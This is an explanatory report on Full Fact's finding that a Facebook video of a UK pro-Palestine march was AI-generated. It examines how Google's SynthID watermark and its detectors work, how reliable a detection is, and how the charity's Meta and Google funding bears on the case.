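# The AI-Generated Video of a UK Pro-Palestine March, September 2026

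## The video and Full Fact's verdict

On 29 September 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that a Facebook video of a huge pro-Palestine march in the United Kingdom was entirely AI-generated. Its main evidence was SynthID, Google's watermark for AI content, which is a signal hidden in the pictures or sound that software can detect. Large pro-Palestine marches have been common in London and other British cities since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, so a casual viewer had little reason to find another one strange.

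The post was a reel, Facebook's format for short videos. Its caption began "UK peoples Stand with Palestine", followed by a Palestinian flag and "free Palestine free Gaza". The video looks as if it was filmed from a tall building. In Full Fact's *Video of huge pro-Palestine rally in the UK is AI-generated* (2026), the journalist Elise Hutchinson took the post to suggest that a mass march had recently happened in the UK. The caption names no city, date or organiser. If it had named a city and a date, a reporter could have rung the police or looked for other people's footage of the same streets. Because "UK" is the only detail given, most of the evidence has to come from the video file.

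Hutchinson cites the watermark first. Both the audio and the visuals carry Google's SynthID, and she adds that there are "other tell-tale signs it is fake". If someone had laid artificial crowd noise over real footage, a detector should find the watermark only in the audio. A clip with the watermark in both looks much more like the output of a model that generates pictures and sound together. Still, both findings rely on Google's watermarking system, so they are not independent evidence. The other signs do not depend on that system. Fact checkers usually use the phrase to mean visual glitches typical of AI video. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated*, about a fake street interview from May 2026, describes background flags that melt into one another when the footage is slowed down.

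The march video was the third AI-generated video of a crowd on British streets that Full Fact covered within a week. It came days after *AI-generated video of people marching in London shared online* (2026), published on 23 September, and *AI-generated video of Manchester protest shared on social media* (2026), published on 25 September.

### What remains unknown

The maker of the video is unknown. The account that posted the reel may have made it or copied it from elsewhere, as Facebook users often do. The odd English of "UK peoples" in the caption is weak evidence that the maker was foreign, because anyone who reposts a video can write a new caption.

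The tool used to make the video is also unknown. The phrase "Google's SynthID watermark" can mislead, because Google owns the watermark but other companies also use it. Full Fact's check of the cost of living video says SynthID is added to content made with Google or OpenAI tools. Earlier in September 2026, the charity examined a picture of the home secretary in a Palestinian scarf, and its *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced the picture's SynthID watermark to OpenAI. SynthID alone therefore does not show that a Google video model made the march video, though that is the obvious guess.

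Outsiders also don't know why the video was made. The caption is friendly to the Palestinian cause, but its writer could have been a sincere supporter or someone who only wanted reactions and shares and had noticed that posts about Gaza get them.

### Full Fact and its funders

Full Fact is a registered charity founded in 2009 and based in London, according to the business news site BusinessCloud. It has a cross-party board and belongs to two bodies that assess fact checkers against a code of standards, the International Fact-Checking Network and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Its funding deserves more scrutiny than usual here because Meta owns the platform where the video appeared, Google's technology provided the main evidence, and both companies have been among Full Fact's largest funders.

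The 2024 total below comes from Charlotte Tobitt's *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss* (2026), in the trade publication Press Gazette. The other sums come from Full Fact's *Funding*, which lists everyone who gave the charity more than £25,000.

| Income | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, for fact-checking posts on its platforms | £353,475 | £342,712 |
| Facebook UK, for AI tools for fact checkers in Africa | none listed | £64,167 |
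| Google and a Google-backed fund, listed grants added up | £848,507 | £360,109 |
| Full Fact's total income | £2.9 million | £3,054,478 |

In 2025, the two companies together supplied about a quarter of the charity's income. On 16 October, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, which had come to more than £1 million in the previous year. The grants on the public list for 2024 total about £150,000 less than that figure. The charity said it thought Google and other big American technology companies were acting on a perceived need to please the Trump administration. At the end of the year, it cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its staff. Mark Frankel, its head of public affairs, told Tobitt in June 2026 that it was probably producing fewer fact checks than a year earlier.

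Frankel also said that Full Fact still talked to Google, still used SynthID to help judge whether something had been manipulated, and hoped that Google would one day pay again. At the time of the march video, then, Google was a former funder that the charity wanted back. Full Fact's later reporting suggests that it was not trying to promote Google's product to regain that funding. Three weeks after the march verdict, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not, and Google updated the tool. That finding also weakens the march case, because it shows that the detector's positive results can be disputed.

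The amount Full Fact can earn from Meta, by contrast, depends on how much checking it does. Full Fact has checked Facebook posts since January 2019 as part of Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. Outside organisations rate posts, and Meta attaches their findings. Full Fact had checked more than 2,750 cases under the programme by the time of its 2025 annual report (Full Fact, 2025). Meta announced the end of the programme in the United States in January 2025, but according to its *How fact-checking works*, it still relies elsewhere on independent fact checkers certified by one of the two standards bodies.

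The march check almost certainly belongs to this paid work. Hutchinson's article includes an image labelled "FAKE rating" and is tagged "Social media", which Full Fact's *Social media* page reserves for checks done under the Meta programme. Payment by volume gives the charity a reason to check more Facebook posts, and perhaps to favour those it can settle quickly, presumably including a video with a detectable watermark. It seems less likely to tilt a verdict towards "fake", because nothing in Full Fact's description ties the money to the outcome. Full Fact says that its funders have no input into editorial decisions.

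### How Full Fact chooses and checks claims

The Meta partnership has some influence on what Full Fact checks. In an explainer on how it picks its subjects, Full Fact (2025) lists many considerations, including whether it can check a claim through the partnership and so add information directly to the post. It gives more weight to how prominent the claim is, how often people repeat it, and how much harm it could do to the public, to particular groups or to the democratic process. Staff take turns monitoring newspapers, websites and social media, and the charity's own AI tools search for claims at a larger scale, especially repeats of ones it has already checked. Full Fact's *Frequently asked questions* presents those tools as supporting human checkers, not replacing them.

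Full Fact's *How we fact check* sets out the charity's fixed routine for checking a claim. The checker works out exactly what the claim is, then tries to contact whoever made it, unless the source is self-evident. The checker then gathers evidence, consulting outside experts where the staff lack the knowledge. The charity aims for at least two sources for the central point of a check, unless only one relevant source exists. A second researcher reviews every article before it is published.

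Full Fact also promises to disclose anything readers might want to know about its own position, giving the example of a check on one of its funders. Its check of the video is not quite the same case, but readers might well want to know that it relied on a former funder's technology and concerned a post on a current funder's platform.

### AI-generated, AI-edited and miscaptioned

Full Fact's verdict of "AI-generated" means that a model made the scene from scratch. The video shows no real crowd, from the UK or anywhere else, and there is no original footage to find.

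AI-edited media is a real recording that someone has changed with an AI tool. Full Fact examined a video that seemed to show people attacking a group with an anti-fascist flag. Someone had used AI to make it from an old image of a protest in Portsmouth. The video is a borderline case because all the movement and violence were AI-generated, but the original image showed a real protest, and a fact-checker who finds that image can show exactly what the AI added.

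A miscaptioned recording is genuine footage that someone presents as showing another time, place or event. Full Fact's *Old video of crowd running through streets of Sheffield* (2026), published on the same day as the march verdict, covers footage from August 2024 that people were passing off as an event of September 2026. The crowd did run through Sheffield, and only the date was wrong. A watermark detector would not have helped, because the video contained no AI content.

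The categories can overlap. In May 2026 people shared a picture of a vast crowd as the Unite the Kingdom march, a rally that the activist Tommy Robinson had organised in London on the 16th. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* reports that the picture contained SynthID and had been online since at least February. Others wrongly insisted that it showed a Shakira concert on Copacabana Beach in Brazil, which took place on 2 May. The picture was therefore both AI-generated and falsely linked to two real events that happened after it appeared online.

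Full Fact wrote that Google's tools had "either made or edited" that picture. The same uncertainty applies to the march video, because SynthID can appear in content that a tool created or only altered. Full Fact described the watermark the same way when it found it in the pictures and sound of a fake Birmingham protest in April 2026. SynthID alone is therefore not enough to show that the march video was AI-generated, and Hutchinson's other signs provide the additional evidence.

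This report uses "watermark" for a hidden mark and "visible label" for a logo or line of text that anyone can see, though journalists and fact checkers often call both watermarks. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, people shared pictures of the Hollywood sign in flames nearly 3,000 times, although the sign never caught fire. Full Fact reports that an uncropped copy of one picture still had the logo of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Full Fact calls that logo a watermark, but it is a visible label, and someone had removed it by cropping the picture. SynthID is invisible, so it has no logo to crop out, but a person scrolling past the march video on Facebook would have had no warning from it unless they or someone else ran the video through a detector.

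## How SynthID marks video and sound

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced SynthID for images in August 2023, then added sound in November 2023 and video in May 2024. Rijo reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) that by May 2026 Google counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos and 60,000 years of marked audio.

The most detailed public account of the technique covers still images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained the image watermark, how it detects the watermark, and how well one version held up in tests. The paper is a good starting point for the march video because Google modelled its video watermark on the image one.

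### Hiding a signal in a finished image

The system has an encoder, $f$, that very slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder, $g$, that estimates whether the encoder has changed any given picture. The decoder needs neither the original picture nor the prompt that produced it, so a fact checker can test whatever copy is circulating.

Google adds the watermark after a model generates the picture, while some other methods build it into the generation process. Adding it afterwards slightly reduces quality, which some built-in methods avoid. But one watermark then works for every model Google has now or builds later, and other companies can apply it without changing their own models.

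Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to solve this problem:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is an image, $\tau$ is a random alteration such as compression, cropping or a colour filter, and $\ell$ is the decoder's penalty for a wrong answer. The first term applies to an image that the encoder has marked and the software has then altered, where the right answer is +1, "watermark present". The second term applies to an altered image with no watermark, where the right answer is −1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means that training averages the penalties over many images and alterations. The condition at the end keeps the watermark invisible by requiring $d(x,f(x))$, which measures how different the marked image looks from the original, to stay below the limit $\epsilon$.

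In one round of training, the encoder might mark a photograph of a street, which the software then shrinks and compresses. If the decoder misses the watermark, training changes both the encoder and the decoder a little. Over many rounds, the encoder shifts towards patterns that survive compression, and the decoder gets better at recognising what is left of them.

No automatic measure of visible difference is reliable enough to check the limit $\epsilon$, so Gowal and colleagues depended heavily on people. Team members looked at marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate within ten points of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Outside raters saw one picture at a time and looked for flaws. In the published comparison, each watermarking method received 10,000 ratings on 1,000 AI-generated images, half for marked versions and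 half for unmarked ones. Google's method added the fewest visible flaws.

Simple pictures, such as logos, black-and-white images and nearly uniform backgrounds, are the hardest to mark invisibly because they have little texture to hide a pattern in. A dense crowd filmed from above has a lot of texture, so the march video was probably easy to mark.

### Deciding whether a watermark is there

The decoder first outputs a score, and the system counts a picture as marked if its score is above a threshold, $\kappa$. The true positive rate is the share of marked pictures in which the detector finds the watermark, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked pictures in which it wrongly reports one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, because the detector finds more damaged watermarks but also produces more false alarms.

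Gowal and colleagues set the threshold after training to reach a chosen false positive rate. In their main tests that rate was 0.1%, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms in a million unmarked pictures. Google's public tools may use a stricter or looser setting. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documents that accompany the public detector.

The paper also describes how the system can decline to answer. The system stores the scores of pictures known to be marked and pictures known to be unmarked, and compares each new score with both sets. Suppose it has 9,999 unmarked pictures, and only four of them score at least as high as the new one. The method then puts the chance of an unmarked picture scoring this high at (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05%, so the system can call the new picture marked and still keep its false positive rate below 0.1%. A second calculation tests whether the score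 is too low for a marked picture. If the score could plausibly belong to either set, the system can abstain.

These guarantees depend on the stored pictures resembling the ones people upload. If users mostly submit badly compressed copies, the stored sets need such copies too. In Gowal and colleagues' design, engineers can add altered versions and update the sets after release, which is easier than retraining the decoder.

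Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can also return an unclear result. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, this commonly happens because the content is too simple to hold a watermark or the AI edit was too small.

### The hidden message

A watermark can also contain a message, called the payload. SynthID-O, the still-image version that Google offers to partner companies, stores 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is more than enough to give every company and user a different code.

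Google trained detection and payload reading as separate tasks, so a detector can report a watermark without working out who made the content. But when several companies share the system, Google needs the payload to tell them apart. This is presumably how a checking tool traced the SynthID watermark in the picture of Shabana Mahmood to OpenAI. If the march video has a similar payload, Google could probably narrow down which company's tool made it.

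Reading the whole message is harder than detecting that a watermark exists. In the tests, 99.59% of SynthID-O's individual bits were still correct after alterations of random strength. A message has 136 bits, so if errors struck each bit independently, only about 57% of messages would be read without an error. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the most damaged pictures. Engineers can also repeat information within the message so that the detector can correct errors, though the tests did not use this method.

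Invisibility, robustness and payload size trade off against one another. A stronger pattern survives more damage but is easier to see, and a longer message spreads the same faint signal across more bits. StegaStamp, an older academic method in the comparison, is an example of a bad compromise. Its watermark survived added noise and loss of picture quality almost perfectly, but raters found more flaws in its pictures than in those from any other method. It still failed on most pictures after the harshest cropping, rotation and similar changes.

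### How well SynthID-O survived damage

Gowal and colleagues tested robustness on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, resized to 512 by 512 pixels. They applied 30 common alterations, sorted into six groups, at random strengths in one set of tests and at their harshest settings in the other. They used one threshold throughout, chosen to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the harshest alterations. This is stricter than choosing a new threshold for each alteration, which would be impossible in real use because the alterations to a file are unknown.

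The table gives the true positive rates. Its last column is for Watermark Anything, an open method from Meta's researchers, which came second overall.

| Alteration | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest | Watermark Anything, harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 together | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| Text and logos laid over the picture | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
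| Picture quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Geometry, such as cropping and rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combinations | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |

At the harshest settings, the detector missed about 28 of every 10,000 marked copies. It did worst when several changes were combined, missing about one copy in 50. Such combinations are realistic, because a widely shared post may be cropped, compressed and captioned in turn.

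Some of the advantage comes from training detection separately. When Gowal and colleagues judged the same pictures only by how many payload bits matched, SynthID-O's detection rate under the harshest alterations fell to just under 99% overall and to about 92% for combined alterations.

These results are strong, but they come from Google's test of its own product, and Rijo points out that no independent check accompanies them. The pictures were also small by modern standards, as ImageNet photographs average 469 by 387 pixels. In a further test that kept the photographs at their original sizes, SynthID-O's overall rate under the harshest alterations was lower, though still above 97%. The 30 alterations are ones that people make with a phone or an app, so the test gives little evidence of how well the watermark would survive someone trying to defeat it.

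More basically, every figure is for still images, not video. According to the paper, its conclusions about deployment and the threats a watermark faces also hold for other media, including audio. That is a reasonable claim about engineering, but it doesn't provide a detection rate. Google's descriptions of its video and audio watermarks don't give true or false positive rates either, so 99.72% can't be quoted as the accuracy of the march video's result.

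### Video frames

SynthID marks a video by embedding a signal directly in the pixels of every frame, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). This video watermark first appeared on output from Veo, Google's video model.

Because SynthID marks every frame of a video, someone who trims a clip or takes a screenshot still copies part of the signal. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second contains 240 marked frames, but the same compression or filter usually damages them all, so they do not amount to 240 independent tests.

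More frames also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose a detector tested each frame at a false positive rate of 0.1% and flagged the whole video after a single hit. If the frames were independent, it would wrongly flag about 21% of unmarked ten-second clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a detector should still combine the results from all the frames or set a much stricter threshold for each. Google does not explain in its public descriptions how SynthID handles this.

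### The sound track

The watermark in the sound is separate from the one in the pictures. Google DeepMind first described it in *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023), for its music model, Lyria. The software turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, a two-dimensional chart of the frequencies present at each moment, and adds the watermark there. Because a spectrogram resembles a picture, engineers can hide a pattern in it with methods similar to those they use for images. The watermark changes the frequencies of the recording too slightly for people to hear.

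Google designed the audio watermark to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Detectors can also identify which parts of a recording carry the watermark, which helps when an editor has mixed real and AI-generated sound.

The video and audio carry separate watermarks, so damage to one track need not affect the watermark in the other. If someone plays a pop song over the sound of a fake march, the audio watermark may become hard to detect, but the one in the images remains.

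### Why a Facebook upload need not destroy it

Platforms such as Facebook usually compress videos again when people upload them. The software, called a codec, saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. An invisible watermark consists of that kind of detail, so compression can damage it.

*COVER* (2026), a research paper on a rival method, identifies codec compression as the one step that almost every real video goes through. It argues that earlier video watermarks treat compression as one kind of damage among many and are not designed as a whole around surviving it. Its own method puts the signal in a compact description of the video, from which software can rebuild the frames, instead of in fine pixel detail. The criticism applies to video watermarks in general, and the paper's case for its own method is stronger if the problem looks unsolved. But the criticism is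 a good reason not to assume that strong results on still images carry over to a Facebook reel.

SynthID's watermark is part of the pictures and sound, so it remains when a platform removes a file's metadata. The image version was trained on compressed copies, so its encoder learned to use patterns that compression tends to leave intact. According to Google's help page, the watermark usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression, but may be lost after many alterations.

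Journalists' experience fits that description. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, reviewed the main detection tools after the summer of 2026 and warned that SynthID detection can struggle with heavily compressed or filtered files (EBU, 2026). Its staff also saw the tool miss a Google AI-generated image when they photographed it on a screen. Photographing a screen adds glare, a new angle and the screen's pixel grid, so it alters an image much more than an ordinary upload does.

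The best evidence for the march video is Full Fact's positive result for both the video and audio tracks. If the watermark was there from the start, enough of it survived to be detected after whatever Facebook and earlier sharers did to the file.

### Checking a file in Gemini

The easiest way to look for the watermark is to upload a file to Gemini and ask whether Google AI made it. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* introduced the service for still images, and video followed in December 2025. Gemini scans the sound and the pictures separately and gives the seconds in which it found a watermark. In Google's example, Gemini reports SynthID in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals.

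A stretch of video can test positive even if only part of it has the watermark. Gemini's answer also combines the scan with "its own reasoning", so a careful user should separate the watermark result from any comment about how the scene looks.

Videos must be shorter than 90 seconds and no larger than 100 MB. Sound files can run for up to an hour. In any 24 hours, a user gets roughly ten checks each for images, videos and sound, up to a total of five minutes of video and three hours of sound. That is enough for most reels, though a newsroom could reach the limits on a busy day.

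If Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, Google AI may still have created or edited the content. Google's help page says that it did not, but the same page says that a heavily altered file can lose its watermark. Google's statement would have been false for the EBU's photograph of a screen.

Gemini recognises only watermarks from Google's tools, so if Full Fact used it on the march video, the result would point to a Google tool. Full Fact may instead have used the SynthID Detector, which recognises watermarks from several companies' tools.

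### The SynthID Detector

Google launched the SynthID Detector, a separate website, for testers in May 2025. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) described it as a portal for identifying content made with Google AI. Journalists and researchers were among the first users. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a public version that also covers partners' tools on 7 October 2026, eight days after Full Fact's verdict on the march video.

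*Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can now use the tool. It accepts 11 image formats, three video formats and six audio formats. The result is either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected". For video and sound, but not images, the tool also marks the segments that contain a watermark.

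Rijo's account of the site's guidance is more cautious than Gemini's help page. A positive result means an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. In very rare cases, the detector can flag content that never had a watermark. A negative result does not rule out AI, because the file may come from a tool that does not use SynthID or may have lost its watermark. Google advises people to upload the best copy they can find and look for other evidence before deciding. For a fact checker, this means downloading the original reel, since a screen recording degrades the file further.

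The site has a daily limit and bans automated bulk checks. It deletes uploads after checking them but keeps a digital fingerprint of each for 24 hours. Google may want the limits partly for security, because someone trying to remove a watermark can alter a file, test it and try again. Gowal and colleagues list query limits as one defence. Opening the detector to everyone makes such trial and error easier than when only selected testers had access.

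### Which companies use it

The public detector covers four companies. They do not all mark the same kinds of media.

| Company | What it marks with SynthID | Where the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, sound and text | Gemini, Search, Chrome and the SynthID Detector, for images, video and sound |
| OpenAI | Images since May 2026, sound since July 2026 | OpenAI's own tool and the SynthID Detector |
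| Nvidia | Video from its Cosmos models, to begin with | SynthID Detector |
| Kakao, a South Korean internet company | Not specified in Google's list of partners | SynthID Detector |

The list is still changing, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Apple will join soon. In May 2026 TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* also named the AI voice company ElevenLabs among the new adopters, but the detector's list did not include ElevenLabs in October. ElevenLabs' documentation describes its own audio watermark, which no other company's platform can detect.

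OpenAI's use of SynthID matters most for the march video because Full Fact has said that the watermark appears in content from both Google and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced the watermark for images on 19 May 2026 and for sound on 31 July. An update on 5 October extended OpenAI's content marking to text in the European Union, where the law now requires it. None of these announcements includes video. OpenAI's checking tool doesn't accept video either, and the EBU reports that journalists have tried uploading screenshots from clips instead.

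A SynthID watermark in a video's frames is therefore more likely to come from Google than from OpenAI. This favours a Google video model but does not prove that one was used. Someone could animate a marked OpenAI image with another company's tool, and part of the watermark might survive, but that would not explain the watermark in the sound. Nvidia's models are also possible, though they seem an unlikely choice for a Facebook reel.

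Meta does not use SynthID on its own AI content. It has a rival watermark, Content Seal, and released a public detector for it in the summer of 2026. The EBU cites a Reuters analysis from July in which the detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI-generated images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has also launched a detector for content made with its own tools. A fact checker who knows nothing about a video's origin may have to try several websites, and all of them will miss a video from a model that adds no watermark. Classifiers, which judge content by its appearance or sound, are meant to detect such videos.

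### Content Credentials

Many AI companies also attach Content Credentials, a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021.

When a tool creates a picture, it writes the record into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it, and adds a cryptographic signature. Editing software that supports the standard adds and signs its own entry. A checker can then see which company signed each entry. If someone changes the file without updating the record properly, the signature no longer matches and the checker reports an error.

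A credential can list the tool used and the edits made, while a SynthID result usually shows only that a participating AI tool was involved. Cameras can add credentials too, so credentials can also support a claim that footage is real. SynthID can't support that claim, because many fake videos lack its watermark, just as real ones do.

Credentials are easily lost, because a screenshot, a change of file format or an upload to a website can remove them even when nobody means to hide anything. OpenAI therefore uses a watermark as well as a credential, since the watermark may survive after the credential and the detail it supplies are gone. Gemini checks for both, but it accepts only recent versions of the credential standard and cannot read credentials stored separately from the file.

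Gowal and colleagues also explored a third method, in which the company stores a compact fingerprint of everything its models generate and searches those fingerprints for a match. This method needs no mark in the file, so there is nothing to remove. But each new picture adds to storage costs and the risk of a false match, so the company can keep fingerprints only for a limited time. If Google kept such a record of its videos, it might be able to confirm that the march clip was one of them. Outsiders cannot run that search, and a reel that people have downloaded and reposted will often have lost its credentials, so a fact checker usually has only the watermark.

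## What a detected watermark proves

Full Fact's case against the march video starts with a detector's result and ends with a claim about the world, that no camera filmed this march. Hutchinson doesn't spell out the steps between them, but the argument needs something like these:

1. A detector reported SynthID in both the pictures and the sound.
2. Detectors rarely report a SynthID watermark that isn't there.
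3. SynthID gets into a file only when certain AI tools make or edit the content.
4. If both the pictures and the sound have the watermark, a model generated the whole scene.
5. Therefore nobody filmed the march in the video.

Anyone with a copy of the reel can now check the detector's report by repeating the test. The weakest step in the argument is inferring from two watermarks that the whole scene was generated. Full Fact's verdict is only about the footage, so a real march could still have taken place in the same week.

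### How often a detection is right

The chance that a detection is right depends partly on how common marked videos are among the ones people check, so a false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't mean that 99.9% of detections are right.

Let $t$ be the true positive rate, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the share of checked videos that have the watermark. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

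$$P(\text{marked}\mid\text{detected})=\frac{t\,p}{t\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

As an illustration, the table uses 99.7% for $t$ and 0.1% for $f$, which are close to the figures from Google's still-image tests.

| Marked videos among 1,000 checked | Correct detections | False detections | Chance that a detection is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 299.1 | 0.7 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 9.97 | 0.99 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 50% |

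The detector is equally good in every row. When only 10 videos have the watermark, the other 990 still produce about one false alarm, so roughly one detection in 11 is wrong. When only one video has it, about half of detections are wrong.

The march video probably belongs near the top of the table. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. If a quarter of the files it tested had SynthID, a detection would be right 99.7% of the time. Many AI fakes come from tools that don't add the watermark, but even if only one in ten of the fakes had it, the figure would be about 96%. Fact checkers also tend to run the detector on videos that already look suspicious, which raises the share of marked files.

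The share of marked files could be much lower on a platform that scans everything its users post. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to end up checking most of the content that people share on the web. If marked files are rare there, a false-alarm rate that hardly matters to a newsroom would cause many ordinary photos to be wrongly labelled.

### False alarms in practice

All of this assumes that false alarms are as rare as 0.1%. The best reason to doubt that is Full Fact's later investigation of the five politicians' images, which the charity described as "apparently real".

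The five false alarms can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many genuine pictures the detector checked. If it checked 5,000, five false alarms would match a rate of 0.1%. If it checked 50, the rate would be 10%, and a detection would be right only 81% of the time even if 300 of the 1,000 videos were marked.

Some of the five pictures may have had a real watermark. Someone in a politician's office could have brightened a photograph with an AI tool, and the politician could have denied using AI in good faith. But Google updated its detection tool after the investigation, which suggests Google was at least partly at fault.

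Any fault the update corrected may have been present when Full Fact tested the reel. But the investigation concerned still images, and the reel's audio also tested positive. Full Fact could remove much of the doubt by retesting the reel with the updated detector.

### What the second watermark adds

If the picture test and the sound test each give a false alarm on one in 1,000 unmarked videos, and their errors are independent, both would give a false alarm on the same video once in a million. If 10 in 1,000 videos carried the watermark in both picture and sound, a detection by both tests would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 91% when only one test is used.

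There is some reason to expect false alarms in the pictures and the sound to be independent, because the two watermarks are separate. An odd texture in the crowd that causes a false alarm in the pictures has no effect on the sound track. But a user sees both results through the same software, and a fault in that software can make both wrong. If half of all false alarms in the pictures came with a false alarm in the sound, a double detection would be right about 95% of the time, which is not much better than the 91% for the pictures alone.

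*Warning* (Schenk, 2026) describes a case of this failure, which the fact-checking site Lead Stories found in Gemini after getting contradictory answers about one video. Schenk made a picture of a robot with Gemini, photographed a real person with a phone, and made a short video of each. In each of four chats, he uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one, varying the order, and asked after each upload whether the file had a SynthID watermark. Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file every time. It could therefore have reported a watermark in a genuine march video uploaded after an AI clip, however good the decoder was.

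Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and the site confirmed this in its own tests. That was more than two months before the march verdict, so this particular fault should not have affected it. Schenk advised at the time starting a new chat for every file, which is still an easy precaution.

Gemini has also contradicted itself about a single picture. In January 2026 the White House posted an image of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, less than an hour after the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with her looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three tests of the image:

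- Gemini first reported that SynthID showed Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of it. The Intercept published a story that relied on this result.
- Hours later, asked again, Gemini called the image "an authentic photograph" and didn't mention SynthID at all.
- Less than an hour after that, it reported that according to SynthID the image was not made with Google AI.

Google's staff could not reproduce the first result, and the journalists had no other detector that could settle it. The first result may have been a false positive, or the last may have missed a real watermark. Either way, the image was doctored. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said that she had not cried, and the White House didn't dispute the alteration. The story's main point was therefore right, but its evidence that Google's AI was involved was weak.

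A chatbot's reply is a poor record of a test. A much better record is the same result from two separate sessions, or from the standalone detector, with the times at which the watermark appears.

### Which tools add it

A detected watermark can sometimes show which company's tool made or edited the content. In August 2026, the charity Full Fact examined a video of a supposed London march for halal food. Its article *Video of ‘British Muslims’ marching for ‘halal standards’ is an AI fake* reports "a SynthID for Google" throughout both the visuals and the audio.

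The watermark in the picture of Shabana Mahmood pointed to OpenAI instead, but only the original photograph could show what the tool had changed. In the original, she wears neither the Palestinian scarf nor the green coat seen in the shared version, so Full Fact judged that someone had edited the picture with AI.

The list of tools that add the watermark is growing, and Apple is due to join it. If Apple adds the watermark when people retouch photos on their phones, many more genuine pictures will have it, and "SynthID detected" will be weaker evidence that a scene is invented.

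Watermarks can also be removed or forged, so a detection deserves more suspicion when someone would gain from discrediting the footage.

### Made or edited

SynthID appears in edited content as well as generated content, so detecting it in a video of a march does not prove that the crowd was generated. A supporter may have used an AI tool to sharpen footage of a real crowd.

Full Fact's *Fake AI videos depict large crowds of Muslims praying in London streets* covers four videos, all with SynthID watermarks in both the pictures and the sound. The charity still relied on other clues to conclude that the videos were "almost certainly wholly generated", so it doesn't treat watermarks in both as proof that a model made the whole scene.

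The table shows what a detector should find in different kinds of video if every AI tool used adds SynthID and the watermark survives.

| How someone made the video | Watermark in pictures | Watermark in sound | Was there a real crowd? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage with AI crowd noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Real footage sharpened with AI, original sound | Yes | No | Yes |
| Compilation of real clips and one AI clip | In part | In part, if the AI clip has its own sound | In the real clips |
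| Real footage sharpened with AI, plus AI sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real photograph animated with AI, plus AI sound | Yes | Yes | Yes, but AI made the movement |
| Scene generated from a written prompt | Yes | Yes | No |

Real footage with false sound is a familiar kind of fake. GB News' *King Charles falsely shown discussing ‘political instability’ in AI fake videos* describes clips that put a synthetic voice over real footage of Keir Starmer's press conferences. The voice didn't match his lips, and Full Fact strongly suspected that AI had generated it. The double detection is good evidence that the march video isn't this kind of fake.

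The headline result can mislead readers when a video is a compilation, like the one in Full Fact's *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier* (2026), published on the same day as its march verdict. If one clip in such a compilation has SynthID, "Watermark detected" is correct for the file but is not evidence against the other clips. A checker can use the segment times to see which clip the result refers to. The march reel appears to be a single shot from a tall building, so this is of little concern there.

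Real footage that has been sharpened with AI and given AI sound is harder to rule out. Someone could take blurry phone footage of a real London march, clean it up with one of Google's tools and replace the wind noise with AI-generated music. The video and the audio would then both test positive, and the post would be broadly true. But this takes more work than typing a prompt, and people with real footage of an enormous march would have good reason to keep the original sound, because it helps show that they were there.

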